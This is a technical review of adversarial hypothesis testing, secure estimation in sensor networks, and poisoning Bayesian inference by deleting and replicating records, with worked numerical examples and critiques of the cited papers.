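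This derivation treats each record as fake with probability ε, whereas Barni and Tondi fix the number of fakes. The difference hardly matters in long sequences, because the share of fakes is usually close to ε. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) relates the two versions in the same way for estimating a distribution.

If d is above the limit, the defender can win. Whatever the attacker adds and the defender removes, what remains is

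P + (ε/(1 − ε)) (A − B)

which is never farther than ε/(1 − ε) from P. If Q lies beyond that distance, no deletion makes the reference data match it, and both error probabilities fall exponentially as the sequences grow. The quantity ε/(1 − ε) is simply the number of fakes per genuine record. The same ratio limited how far an attacker could move Kloft and Laskov's centroid.

For example, let X be a fair coin and Y a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The distance between them is 0.3, and ε/(1 − ε) equals 0.3 when ε is 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. Suppose the genuine reference data are 500 heads and 500 tails, and the attacker adds 300 heads. The defender sees 800 heads and 500 tails and knows that 300 of these records are fake. If the fakes are all heads, the genuine data were 500 heads and 500 tails, as expected from X. If they are all tails, the genuine data were 800 heads and 200 tails,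 as expected from Y. The defender could not tell which coin produced the genuine data even with a million flips in the same proportions.

With only 200 fake heads, the defender would see 700 heads and 500 tails. Removing 200 tails gives at most 70% heads, so a long test sequence with 80% heads would stand out.

This agrees with Barni and Tondi's formula, which gives the critical fraction of fakes as d/(1 + d). In their example, one coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other 70%, so the critical fraction is 28.6%. The critical fraction can't exceed one half, and it reaches one half only when the two sources have no symbols in common.

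The attack works largely because the defender is cautious. The 300 fake heads raise the share of heads in the reference data only from 50% to 61.5%. A naive defender who trusted this figure would still reject a long sequence with 80% heads, and the attacker would need 60% fakes to raise that share to 80%. But the naive defender would also reject genuine sequences from the fair coin. To avoid those false alarms, a cautious defender must accept any sequence with 50% to 80% heads.

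Researchers in robust statistics reached the same limit by studying contaminated samples. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) explains that two distributions within ε/(1 − ε) of each other are indistinguishable when an arbitrary fraction ε of the sample is contaminated. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) uses the same condition to show how precise an interval estimate can be. But corrupt reference data may be more dangerous in practice than a corrupt sample. *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2021) compares how fast errors decline under the two threats and finds that tests are more sensitive to a wrong assumed distribution than to adversarial tampering with the observations.

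### Replacing records and altering the test sequence

An attacker who can replace genuine records needs fewer fakes. Replacing a fraction ε of the records can move the reference frequencies by a distance of ε, and the defender must allow for a replacement of the same size in any direction. The two sources are therefore indistinguishable if

d ≤ 2ε

For the coins, the critical fraction falls from 23% to 15%. The attacker starts with 500 heads and 500 tails and replaces 150 tails with heads, so the defender sees 650 heads and 350 tails. Reversing 150 replacements could give 500 heads and 500 tails, or 800 heads and 200 tails.

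Barni and Tondi mistakenly give a critical fraction of 10% for coins that land heads 30% and 70% of the time. Their general formula gives 20%.

Replacing records is harder to undo than adding them because the attacker also chooses which genuine records to remove. If the defender identified and deleted the 150 fake heads, 500 heads and 350 tails would remain, and the coin would still look biased. When ε is small, replacing records is about twice as effective as adding them. This advantage shrinks as ε approaches one half, where both attacks defeat every test.

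Altering the test sequence lets the attacker get by with fewer fakes still. Barni and Tondi measure the alterations needed with the *earth mover's distance*, the least average change per symbol that turns one distribution into another. If turning over a coin counts as a change of 1, the distance between the two coins is 0.3. With clean reference data, the attacker would have to turn 30% of the test flips from heads to tails. The *security margin*, which Barni and Tondi introduced in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (2014), is the largest average change at which the defender can still tell the sources apart. Fakes in the reference data reduce it to

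d − ε/(1 − ε) if the attacker adds records, or d − 2ε if the attacker replaces them

for coins, and to zero once ε reaches the critical fraction.

| Fakes in the reference data | Test flips to alter if fakes are additions | Test flips to alter if fakes are replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 5% | 24.7% | 20% |
| 10% | 18.9% | 10% |
| 15% | 12.4% | none |
| 23.1% | none | none |

### An unknown fraction of fakes

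The defender's test depends on knowing ε, which a real defender is unlikely to know exactly. Suppose the attacker adds 300 heads to the 1,000 fair flips, but the defender allows for only 200 fakes. Removing 200 heads leaves 600 heads and 500 tails, or 54.5% heads, so the defender will reject long sequences from the genuine coin. Overestimating ε makes the test too lenient. If the attacker adds only 100 heads and the defender allows for 300 fakes, the defender has to accept anything up to 75% heads, when the correct number would have set the limit at 60%.

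In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) studied a defender who knows both distributions exactly but receives a contaminated sample. They constructed cases in which slightly underestimating ε makes the standard robust test fail, with error probabilities that add up to nearly 1 in large samples. Slightly overestimating ε can greatly increase the amount of data needed.

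Their example has three possible outcomes. One source produces them with probabilities of 49%, 50.8% and 0.2%, and the other with probabilities of 50%, 50% and zero. The third outcome is rare, but without contamination it would prove that the data came from the first source. An adversary who can shift 0.1% of the probability can make it equally common under both. The defender then has to rely on the small differences in the other two outcomes, which takes on the order of a million observations. If the adversary can shift only 0.082%, the figure is about 32,000. (Both figures ignore constant factors.)

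These distributions are deliberately awkward, and Vallinayagam and colleagues also prove that errors in ε of around ε² or less never change the amount of data needed by more than a constant factor. They show that a defender who knows only a range for ε should plan for the highest value in that range. They also find that adding, deleting and replacing observations are about equally powerful once ε is rescaled by a factor of at most about two, and that letting the adversary see the data first makes even less difference.

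### Order and length

For a memoryless source, the order of the reference records carries no information, so shuffling hides the fakes perfectly. But many real sources have memory. Fake frames inserted into a video might break its continuity, and a defender who looked only at frequencies would miss this clue. Even without an attack, a test that uses only first-order statistics would accept sequences from a source that alternates between heads and tails as those of a fair coin, because both have the same frequencies. Barni and Tondi suggest extending the game to sources with memory and to continuous data.

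The results also describe what happens as sequences become infinitely long. When the fraction of fakes is near the critical fraction, the defender may need a very long sequence to tell the two coins apart. With a large, clean reference set, about 25 flips are enough to distinguish them with a 5% chance of each error. With 22% fakes, just below the critical fraction, the defender must accept anything up to 78.2% heads, and distinguishing 78.2% from 80% with the same error rates takes more than 5,000 flips.

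The optimal test is impractical at moderate lengths. With 1,000 test flips and 1,000 reference records, 20% of them fake, a defender who tolerates one false alarm in a million would set λ at about 0.02. The correction at this length is about 0.039, which makes the threshold negative, so the test rejects every sequence. The defender would have to set the threshold another way, such as by simulation. *Second-Order Asymptotically Optimal Statistical Classification* (2018) studies a related problem with no attacker and clean reference sequences from both sources.

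### Extensions

Tondi, Merhav and Barni, in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, studied an attacker who also tampers with sequences from the genuine source. Someone jamming a radar, for instance, may want to hide real targets and cause false alarms that waste the defender's resources. Barni and Tondi (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarial Binary Detection*, describe a version in which the attacker is penalized for each change instead of facing a fixed limit, so the game is no longer zero-sum. They acknowledge that the theory is difficult to apply to machine learning, because precise statistical models of the data are hard to build.

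Recent tests can handle richer data and some mismatch between reference and test data, although the mismatch need not come from an attacker. In *Exponentially Consistent Statistical Classification of Continuous Sequences with Distribution Uncertainty*, Zhu and Zhou (2024) developed tests for continuous data. The tests' errors fall exponentially even when reference and test sequences from the same source follow somewhat different distributions. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) replaces the comparison of frequencies with a trained classifier. Its guarantees hold despite a mismatch between training and test data if the classifier can still separate the two hypotheses.

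A defender can get around the limit by checking some of the reference records, since the checks supply information that the corrupted data lack. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) studied this approach in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, for problems such as finding fraudulent transactions. A model trained on separate data scores how unusual each transaction is. The defender then counts how many reference transactions score at least as high as the new one, adds 1, and divides by one more than the total number of reference transactions. If the result is 2% or less, the defender raises an alarm. With clean reference data, this rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 2%.

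Suppose the reference set contains 999 genuine transactions and 50 unnoticed frauds, and the model scores every fraud above every genuine transaction. The defender will raise an alarm only if at most 20 reference transactions score at least as high as the new one. False alarms disappear, but the chance of catching a new fraud drops from 100% to 41%. In nine real datasets, Bashari and colleagues also found fewer false alarms and less power to detect outliers. They note that adversarial contamination could instead raise the false-alarm rate, but in this example 50 fakes with very low scores would raise it only from 2% to 2.1%. An attacker who wants fraud to go unnoticed would do better to plant high-scoring records.

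Deleting the 50 highest-scoring records without checking them would raise the false-alarm rate from 2% to 6.9% if the reference set were clean. Bashari and colleagues instead have someone check the highest-scoring records and remove only the confirmed frauds. In the example, 50 checks would find all 50 frauds and restore the original detection rate. If the attacker had planted 100 frauds, 50 checks would raise the chance of catching a new fraud from 22% to 70%.

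## A sensor network that must decide which model is true

Barni and Tondi's defender only has to decide whether a sequence came from a given source. Someone reading a pressure sensor needs to estimate the pressure, and the right way to calculate it depends on which model is true. Sihag and Tajer consider an analyst who suspects that the assumed model is corrupt, has a list of possible true models, and must use the same data both to choose a model and to estimate the unknown quantity.

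### The list of models

The analyst takes n readings, and each reading has m coordinates, such as one number from each of m sensors. All of them depend on the unknown X, which has a prior distribution π. The assumed model for the data is f₀. An attacker who has tampered with the records or the expert behind f₀ can have corrupted it for up to K of the m coordinates, and each possible set of corrupted coordinates is a separate attack scenario. The number of scenarios is

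T = C(m, 1) + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, K)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j coordinates out of m. With ten sensors and at most two corrupted, T is 10 + 45 = 55. If the attacker can corrupt any number of the ten, T is 1,023.

For each scenario i, the analyst specifies one alternative model, fᵢ, which the data follow if that scenario is true. The analyst also gives each scenario a prior probability pᵢ, where p₀ is the probability of no attack. The prior π for X is the same in every scenario, so the framework covers a corrupted likelihood but not a corrupted prior.

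### Two error rates and a cost

The analyst can make two kinds of mistake about the model. A false alarm means declaring an attack when there is none, and α is the highest false-alarm rate that the analyst will accept. Similarly, β is the highest acceptable missed-attack rate, which Sihag and Tajer define as

Σ wᵢ × P(the analyst does not choose model i, when model i is true)

where the sum runs over the T scenarios and wᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − p₀) is scenario i's share of all attacks. Blaming the wrong sensor therefore counts as a miss, just as overlooking the attack does.

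The analyst cannot make both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate as small as they like. In the pressure sensor example, let the assumed gain be 1 and the only alternative be 0.8, with a prior that puts the pressure at 10 with a standard deviation of 1. If the gain is 1, the average of many readings will settle near the pressure itself, so it should lie around 10, give or take 1. If the gain is 0.8, the average should lie around 8, give or take 0.8. An analyst who declares an attack whenever the average is below 9 will raise a false alarm 16% of the time and miss 11% of attacks. Taking ten thousand readings instead of a hundred hardly helps, because the remaining uncertainty is about the pressure. Without the prior, the analyst could not use the readings to distinguish the two gains at all.

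The other quantity of interest is how accurate the estimates are. Let Jᵢ be the average cost of the estimates, such as their average squared error, when model i is true and the analyst has chosen it. The overall cost J is the largest of J₀, J₁, …, J_T. Sihag and Tajer divide it by J*, the lowest cost that any estimator could achieve if f₀ were certainly true. The result is the *degradation factor*:

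q = J / J*

With 100 readings from the pressure sensor, J* is 0.0099. If the true gain is 0.8 and the analyst realises it, the average squared error is 0.0154, because a weaker signal is harder to estimate in the same noise. So q is 1.55.

A procedure is *(q, β)-secure* if it achieves the smallest possible q among all procedures whose missed-attack rate is at most β. Adding the limit on false alarms gives *(q, α, β)-security*. The analyst's problem is then to

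minimise J over the rule for choosing a model and the estimators, with a missed-attack rate of at most β and a false-alarm rate of at most α.

J excludes every estimate that the analyst makes under the wrong model. If the pressure sensor's gain is 0.8 and the analyst decides it is 1, the estimate is typically wrong by more than 2 units. The squared error is then more than 4, about 400 times J*, but q does not include it. An analyst who never declared an attack would miss every attack and still have a perfect q of 1, so q means little without the corresponding β.

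Sihag and Tajer considered a weighted sum of the costs instead of the largest cost, but this leads to an older problem with no known exact general solution.

### Why each model keeps its ordinary estimator

Although the two decisions depend on each other, the estimators turn out to be simple. Let δᵢ(Y) be the probability that the analyst chooses model i after seeing the data Y, and let fᵢ(Y) be the density of the data under model i, averaged over the prior for X. If Uᵢ is the estimator used under model i, then

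Jᵢ = ∫ δᵢ(Y) fᵢ(Y) C(Uᵢ | Y) dY ÷ ∫ δᵢ(Y) fᵢ(Y) dY

Here C(Uᵢ | Y) is the expected cost of the estimate, given the data, if model i is true.

The estimator appears only in the numerator of Jᵢ, where each possible data set contributes a separate term with a nonnegative weight. The analyst therefore minimises Jᵢ by choosing, for each data set, the estimate with the lowest expected cost under the posterior. This is the ordinary Bayes estimator for model i, which for squared error is the posterior mean. The rule for choosing a model affects only the weights and cannot change the best estimate for a given data set, because the analyst chose the model from those same data and so learned nothing more about X.

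Since each Jᵢ depends only on its own estimator, minimising each one separately also minimises the largest.

Sihag and Tajer give an example in which the unknown is a variance. The readings are normal with variance X, and their mean is 0 if there is no attack and 2 if there is one. The prior for X is a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution, a standard choice for variances, with parameters ζ and φ. Roughly speaking, the prior carries as much information as ζ earlier readings with an average squared deviation of φ. Under a model with mean θ, the best estimate from n readings is

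(ζφ + Σ(Yᵣ − θ)²) / (ζ + n − 2)

With ζ = 4, φ = 1 and a single reading of 2, the estimate is (4 + 4)/3 = 2.67 if the mean is 0, and 4/3 = 1.33 if the mean is 2. The expected squared errors differ more, at 14.2 and 3.6 respectively. The reading is also 5.7 times as probable if the mean is 2, so the attack model has both the higher likelihood and the lower expected squared error for this reading.

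The example works for single readings but not for calculating q. When ζ is 4, readings far from the mean are common enough and cause large enough errors that the average cost is infinite even without an attack. Sihag and Tajer plot q against β for these values, but the ratio is undefined. Any ζ above 4 would avoid the problem.

### Weighing cost against likelihood

With the estimators settled, the analyst still needs a rule for choosing a model. The most probable model is not always the choice that minimises q. Suppose that there is only one attack scenario and that the data can be low, middle or high:

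| Data | Probability with no attack | Probability under attack | Cost of best estimate with no attack | Cost of best estimate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 10% | 1 | 4 |
| Middle | 20% | 30% | 1 | 3 |
| High | 10% | 60% | 1 | 1.2 |

The baseline cost J* is 1. If the analyst declares an attack when the data are middle or high, the missed-attack rate is 10% and the false-alarm rate is 30%. The average cost under attack is (0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 1.2)/0.9 = 1.8, so q is 1.8. If the analyst declares an attack only when the data are high, q falls to 1.2 and the false-alarm rate to 10%, but the missed-attack rate rises to 40%. An analyst who will accept that many misses should therefore not declare an attack when the data are middle, even though middle data are more probable with an attack than without one.

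Sihag and Tajer derive the general rule. Let cᵢ(Y) be the expected cost of the best estimate under model i, and let u be the lowest value of J that the limits on errors allow. For each model, the analyst calculates a score:

A₀ = ℓ₀ f₀(Y) [c₀(Y) − u] + ℓ_β Σ wⱼ fⱼ(Y)

Aᵢ = ℓᵢ fᵢ(Y) [cᵢ(Y) − u] + ℓ_β Σ wⱼ fⱼ(Y) + ℓ_α f₀(Y)

The sum in A₀ covers all the attack scenarios, and the sum in Aᵢ covers all of them except i. The analyst chooses the model with the lowest score.

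The weights ℓ are Lagrange multipliers, non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and reflect how tightly each limit constrains the solution. The terms in ℓ_β and ℓ_α penalise a model in proportion to how well its rivals explain the data. The terms in square brackets bring in the cost. They lower a model's score if its estimate would be cheaper than u, and raise it if the estimate would be dearer. With only one attack scenario and no bracketed terms, the analyst would declare an attack whenever

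f₁(Y)/f₀(Y) > ℓ_α/ℓ_β

This is the standard likelihood-ratio test, which Neyman and Pearson showed has the fewest misses for a given false-alarm rate.

The derivation allows the analyst to choose between models at random, but the optimal rule never needs to. (With only three possible data values, as in the table, an analyst might have to toss a coin to meet a limit of, say, 25% exactly.)

In most designs that detect first and estimate afterwards, fewer detection errors lead to better estimates. Here, q improves as the analyst accepts more misses, and Sihag and Tajer say that this trade-off comes from how they formulated the problem. Part of the improvement arises because J leaves out some errors. When the analyst in the example starts treating middle data as unattacked, the high-error estimates made under attack drop out of J₁, and J does not include the wrong estimates that replace them.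 A lower q need not mean that the analyst's estimates are more accurate on average.

### Finding the rule by bisection

The rule depends on u and the multipliers, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. Minimising J directly is awkward because each Jᵢ is a ratio, with the decision rule in both the numerator and the denominator. Checking whether a particular target is achievable is easier. The condition Jᵢ ≤ u is equivalent to

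∫ δᵢ(Y) fᵢ(Y) [cᵢ(Y) − u] dY ≤ 0

which is linear in the decision rule. For a fixed u, the question becomes a convex optimisation problem: find the rule that makes the worst violation of any condition as small as possible. If that violation is zero or less, the target is achievable.

The analyst starts with a range that must contain the answer and tests its midpoint. If the midpoint is achievable, the answer lies in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half. The analyst then repeats the test on the remaining half. Twenty steps narrow the range by a factor of about a million.

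The test inside each step takes the most computation, because the algorithm tries every combination of multipliers on a grid. With T attack scenarios, there are T + 3 multipliers. One scenario and a grid in steps of 0.1 give 286 combinations. Ten sensors with up to two corrupted have 55 scenarios and 58 multipliers, which give about 250 billion combinations on the same coarse grid.

### Checking one sensor at a time

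For larger networks, Sihag and Tajer propose a cheaper method that examines the coordinates separately. It has four stages:

1. The analyst blends all the attack models into one, weighting each by its share wᵢ, and uses a likelihood-ratio test to decide whether there is any attack.
2. If the test finds one, the analyst calculates a likelihood ratio for each coordinate, comparing its corrupted and uncorrupted distributions over all n readings. The chosen scenario is the set of coordinates with the largest product of ratios.
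3. The analyst estimates X from each coordinate alone and discards any estimate whose expected cost is above a threshold.
4. The analyst combines the remaining estimates, for example in a weighted average.

The second stage saves the most work. To find the largest product, the analyst only needs to select the coordinates with ratios above 1, up to K of them, or the one with the highest ratio if none exceeds 1. The number of ratios grows in proportion to the number of sensors, while the number of scenarios can grow exponentially.

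This shortcut might be expected to identify the corrupted sensors less reliably. Sihag and Tajer prove a theorem that in the long run it does not. As n grows, the probability of choosing the wrong scenario shrinks roughly like e^(−nψ), and the theorem gives the cheaper rule the same *error exponent* ψ as the best possible rule. The exponent is the smallest *Chernoff information* between any two attack models g and h:

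−log min ∫ g(x)^s h(x)^(1−s) dx, over s between 0 and 1

Chernoff information measures how easily data can distinguish two distributions. Suppose an attack shifts the readings of either sensor 1 or sensor 2 by one standard deviation, and X is known. The Chernoff information between the two scenarios is then 1/4, so after 40 readings the best test picks the wrong scenario with probability at most e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

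The theorem has a gap when X is unknown. Its proof treats X as fixed at one value in each coordinate's distributions, but the rule uses distributions averaged over the prior. Suppose two pressure sensors may each have a true gain of 0.8 instead of 1, only sensor 1 is corrupt, and the pressure is 8. The readings centre on 6.4 and 8, and comparing them shows that only sensor 1 has the lower gain. But a rule that uses only sensor 2's readings to classify it will label both sensors corrupt, because a corrupt sensor would also give readings around 8 if the pressure were 10. With the same prior as before, this mistake occurs whenever the pressure is below about 9, which is 16% of the time, and extra readings don't prevent it.

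### Simulated sensor networks

Sihag and Tajer tested the methods on simulated networks of two sensors that report to a central computer. The first simulation compares their rules with Wilson and Veeravalli's 2016 design, which drops a vulnerable sensor and relies on a secure one whenever a test finds an attack. Wilson and Veeravalli choose the false-alarm rate that makes the estimates as accurate as possible, which also fixes the missed-attack rate. Their design therefore gives the analyst a single combination of q and β, while Sihag and Tajer's rules offer a curve of combinations.

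In the simulation, X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The gains are 1 and 4, and an attack adds a random amount between −40 and 40 to the vulnerable sensor's reading. Both methods have a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. Sihag and Tajer report that their rules estimated X considerably better than the other method did.

No rule can have a lower q than the optimal one at the same error rates, so the simulation could show only the size of the gap. That size is doubtful, because the stated settings allow only a small gap. In the 2020 version, the vulnerable sensor has a gain of 1 and the secure one a gain of 4. With one reading from each, ignoring the vulnerable sensor raises the expected squared error from 0.0584 to 0.0621, an increase of 6%.

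Sihag and Tajer first presented the framework in a 2017 conference paper, *Secure Parameter Estimation*, using nearly the same simulation but with the sensors' roles reversed. In that version, an analyst who detects an attack must rely mainly on the weaker sensor. The expected squared error is then about 0.9, or 15 times the baseline, so q should be close to 15 if the analyst detects most attacks. But the paper plots q on a scale from 1 to 1.8.

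In the second test, both sensors are vulnerable, but the attacker can corrupt only one at a time. The gains are 1 and 2, and X is equally likely to lie anywhere between −2 and 2. Corruption raises a sensor's noise variance from 1 to 5. The prior probabilities are 20% for no attack, 20% for an attack on the first sensor and 60% for an attack on the second, assuming an attacker would prefer the more informative sensor. As expected, q fell as the limits on errors loosened. Sihag and Tajer also mapped which model their rule chooses for each pair of readings, and the map differed visibly from that of a rule designed only to identify the true model as often as possible.

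The third test compares the optimal rules with the cheaper method. Both gains are 1, X has a variance of 3, and an attack adds a random amount between −10 and 10. Sihag and Tajer give results for six settings:

| False-alarm rate | Missed-attack rate | q, optimal rules | q, cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6% | 42.0% | 1.151 | 1.491 |
| 4.8% | 47.6% | 1.140 | 1.440 |
| 5.3% | 48.1% | 1.136 | 1.434 |
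| 2.2% | 51.3% | 1.126 | 1.480 |
| 4.8% | 59.5% | 1.060 | 1.434 |
| 2.2% | 64.8% | 1.046 | 1.456 |

By this measure, the optimal rules perform 5% to 15% worse than estimation without an attacker, and the method that takes less computation performs 43% to 49% worse. But q excludes the errors that result when the analyst fails to identify the true model, which happens in 42% to 65% of attacks.

These values of q also look too low for the stated settings. With one reading per sensor, the baseline squared error is 0.43. An analyst who knew which sensor was corrupt and used only the other would have an error of 0.75, or 1.75 times as large. Using the corrupt reading as well would reduce this error only slightly, because a disturbance spread over 20 units leaves little information in it. The table is better evidence that the less demanding method loses accuracy than of how much it loses.

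### Secure and robust estimation

Robust estimation also deals with an uncertain model, but Sihag and Tajer distinguish it from secure estimation by its goal, which is to give the most reliable estimate possible. A robust estimator may identify the true model or average over several models, but it has no set limit on how often it can get the model wrong. Secure estimation requires both a good estimate and a decision about the model that keeps error rates within stated limits.

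For the pressure sensor, a robust analyst could divide the average reading by 0.9 whatever the true gain. If the pressure is 10, this gives 11.1 when the gain is 1 and 8.9 when it is 0.8, an error of 1.1 either way. A secure analyst chooses between the two gains. The right choice gives an estimate close to 10, and the wrong one gives an error of 2 or more. Unlike the robust analyst, the secure analyst also learns whether someone should investigate the calibration log.

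Sihag and Tajer say that their approach includes minimax estimation over a finite list of models, a kind of robust estimation, as a special case. A minimax estimator minimizes the largest average loss across the models. Their definition of J does not seem to support this claim. A minimax estimator would hedge between the models, but without limits on α and β, an analyst can reach a q of 1 by always trusting the assumed gain, and so reporting a pressure of 8 when the true pressure is 10.

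### Does the analyst know enough?

The framework requires a complete list of possible true models, and an analyst who has just discovered a doctored log is unlikely to have one. Suppose the true gain is 0.9 but the list contains only 1 and 0.8. A pressure of 10 gives readings around 9, so the analyst will report a pressure of about 9 or 11.25, both of which are wrong.

Sihag and Tajer reply that the list needs to cover only models far enough from the truth to do damage but close enough to escape detection. Each scenario can also have several alternative models, even infinitely many if the analyst can number them one by one. The theory for the optimal rules stays the same, and T increases. In the method that takes less computation, the analyst must also calculate a ratio for every alternative at every coordinate and look for the best combination. A longer list describes the attack more accurately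 but makes the rules more complex, and they say the right balance depends on the context.

This reply is reasonable for the gain of one sensor, where a list from 0.7 to 1.3 in steps of 0.05 might be enough. It is weaker when the attacker can change the shape of a distribution in many ways at once, because the list would become unmanageable. In the pressure example, a longer list would also make the models harder to tell apart, since neighbouring gains produce almost the same readings. Mistaking a gain of 0.95 for 1 would count as a miss even though the mistake does little damage.

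The missed-attack rate uses only each scenario's share of all attacks, so the analyst does not need to know the prior probability of an attack. With a single scenario, that share is 1, so the analyst needs no prior probabilities.

With several scenarios, however, an attacker can exploit the shares. In the second simulation, attacks on the first sensor make up 25% of the total. An analyst with a β of 25% could miss every one of them and still meet the limit if the rule caught every attack on the second sensor. An attacker who knew this would corrupt the first sensor. Setting a separate limit for each scenario would prevent this but raise q.

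None of the simulations involves corrupted records or a compromised expert. The first borrows a problem about false data injected into a sensor, and the 2017 paper described the whole framework in those terms. Sihag and Tajer defend this choice by arguing that an injected disturbance also changes the distribution of the data, and they present the framework's coverage of injection as an advantage. But a fixed alternative distribution suits a doctored log better than an attacker who injects data, since the attacker can change tactics from one reading to the next. The simulations also start with a given list of corrupted models, so they do not test whether an analyst could construct such a list from suspect records.

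### Estimators that need no list

Other researchers have designed estimators whose only requirement is a limit on how many sensors the attacker controls. They studied manipulated readings, but their results apply equally to a sensor with a doctored gain.

Mo and Sinopoli (2014), in *Secure Estimation in the Presence of Integrity Attacks*, assumed an attacker who knows the true value of X and all the measurements, and who can change a limited number of them in any way. They looked for the estimator with the lowest expected cost against the worst possible manipulation. If the attacker can change at least half of the measurements, the best estimator ignores every measurement and relies on prior information.

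Ren, Mo and colleagues, in *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors*, extended this approach to repeated readings. Their attacker knows the true value and the estimator, and controls a fixed group of sensors that may cooperate. The analyst knows how many sensors the attacker controls but not which ones, and chooses an acceptable error. The best estimator is the one whose worst-case probability of exceeding that error falls fastest as readings accumulate. Ren and colleagues show that such an estimator needs only the average of each sensor's readings, because more detailed data do not improve this rate against the worst attack.

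When all the sensors are alike, the best estimator is a *trimmed mean*, which drops the most extreme sensor averages and takes the mean of the rest. Suppose five pressure sensors report averages of 8, 9.9, 10, 10.1 and 10.2, and one may be corrupt. Dropping the highest and lowest leaves an estimate of 10. The analyst doesn't need to know that the sensor reporting 8 is corrupt or that its true gain is 0.8. Trimming would not help if all five gains came from the same doctored log.

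A network of two sensors shows most clearly what an analyst loses by doing without a list. In Sihag and Tajer's second simulation, the attacker can corrupt one of the two sensors, and so half of the measurements. By Mo and Sinopoli's result, an analyst who assumes nothing about the attack should discard both sensors and report the prior guess. Sihag and Tajer's analyst can still use both, because the list only allows for a corrupted sensor being noisier than usual, which leaves its readings informative. If the attacker has instead changed the gain, the analyst is wrong to trust those readings in this way.

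## Bayesian analyses steered by deleting and copying records

Sihag and Tajer take the corrupted models as given. In a Bayesian analysis, an attacker may be able to produce one just by deleting some genuine records and copying others. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) shows how to choose the records for almost any Bayesian model. In a later paper, *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, Naveiro, Caballero and Juan Maroñas describe an attacker who can target the analyst's decision directly.

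### Weighting the records

The attacker gives each record i a whole-number weight wᵢ. A weight of 0 deletes the record, 1 leaves it alone, and 2 adds a second copy. Let θ stand for all the unknown parameters of the model, π(θ) for the prior, and f(xᵢ | θ) for the likelihood of record i. An analyst who doesn't know about the tampering calculates the *weighted posterior*

π_w(θ) ∝ π(θ) × f(x₁ | θ)^w₁ × … × f(xₙ | θ)^wₙ

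where ∝ means "proportional to". Anything raised to the power 0 is 1, so a deleted record drops out of the product, and a record with a weight of 2 counts twice.

The attacker can make at most B changes in total, so Σ|wᵢ − 1| ≤ B, and no record may appear more than L times. These limits reflect the attacker's limited resources and desire to avoid detection.

Suppose the pressure sensor's calibration log has five entries, all taken at a pressure of 10: 8.6, 9.4, 10, 10.6 and 11.4. They average 10, so an analyst with a flat prior correctly estimates the gain as 1. An attacker who can make two changes deletes the 11.4 and copies the 8.6. The average falls to 9.44 and the estimated gain to 0.944. When clean live readings centre on 10, the analyst will report a pressure of about 10.6.

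### Choosing a target

Carreau and colleagues' attacker specifies a complete *target posterior* π_A, which describes everything the analyst should end up believing about θ. The attacker then looks for the weights that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(π_A ‖ π_w)

Leaving out the part that the weights cannot affect, this means minimising

log Z(w) − Σ wᵢ E_A[log f(xᵢ | θ)]

where E_A is an average over the target posterior and Z(w) is the constant that makes the weighted posterior's probabilities add up to one. If the weights could be fractions, this function would be convex, so a search that always moved downhill could not get stuck short of the minimum. Its slope with respect to the weight of record i is

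E_w[log f(xᵢ | θ)] − E_A[log f(xᵢ | θ)]

where E_w is an average over the weighted posterior. The attacker is comparing how well two sets of beliefs explain the same record. If the record fits the analyst's present beliefs better than the target, reducing its weight helps the attacker. If it fits the target better, copying it helps. The attacker can estimate both averages from random draws of θ and needs no formula for either distribution.

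Specifying a complete target is awkward for an attacker who cares about only one coefficient. Naveiro and colleagues therefore replaced the divergence with the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of distance between distributions that can be restricted to chosen features. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the features, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the averages the attacker wants them to have, the attacker minimises

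Σⱼ (E_w[hⱼ(θ)] − tⱼ)²

This is called moment matching, because averages of this kind are known as moments.

The same formula works for decisions. A Bayesian analyst chooses the action with the highest expected utility. For each rival to the action the attacker wants, the attacker defines a feature as the rival's utility minus the desired action's utility, and sets the target for its average slightly below zero. Once all these averages are negative, the analyst will choose the action the attacker wants.

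Moment matching lets the attacker move the chosen feature further, but with less control over the rest of the posterior. Naveiro and colleagues tested this on 200 simulated records with two correlated predictors, where the attacker wanted to move the first coefficient from about 2 to 0. With 100 changes, moment matching reached 0 but also moved the second coefficient from about −0.8 to 0.7. An attack that targeted a complete posterior moved the first coefficient only to about 0.5, but left the second near −0.6. An analyst who knew that the second coefficient should be negative might notice only the moment-matching attack.

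### Finding the influential records

To find out which records matter, the attacker draws many values of θ from the analyst's posterior and, for each draw, computes the chosen feature and the log-likelihood of each record. If the feature and a record's log-likelihood tend to rise together, their covariance is positive and the record supports high values of the feature. This covariance is the rate at which the feature's average changes as the record's weight increases. An attacker who wants a lower average therefore deletes records with large positive covariances and copies those with large negative ones.

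In the calibration log, the covariance between the gain and the log-likelihood of the 11.4 entry is 0.028. Deleting that entry should therefore lower the estimated gain by about 0.028. The estimate actually falls by 0.035, because each of the four remaining entries has more weight in it.

Every change alters the influence of the remaining records, so the attacker has to decide how often to recalculate it. A *one-shot search* ranks the records once and makes all the changes together. A *step-by-step search* makes one change at a time and ranks the records again after each. A *fractional search* allows fractional weights, adjusts them gradually, and rounds them to whole numbers at the end. Recalculating usually produces a better attack, but it requires sampling from a new posterior each time, which is slow for complex models. None of these methods is certain to find the best set of records,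 so a better search might do more damage with the same budget.

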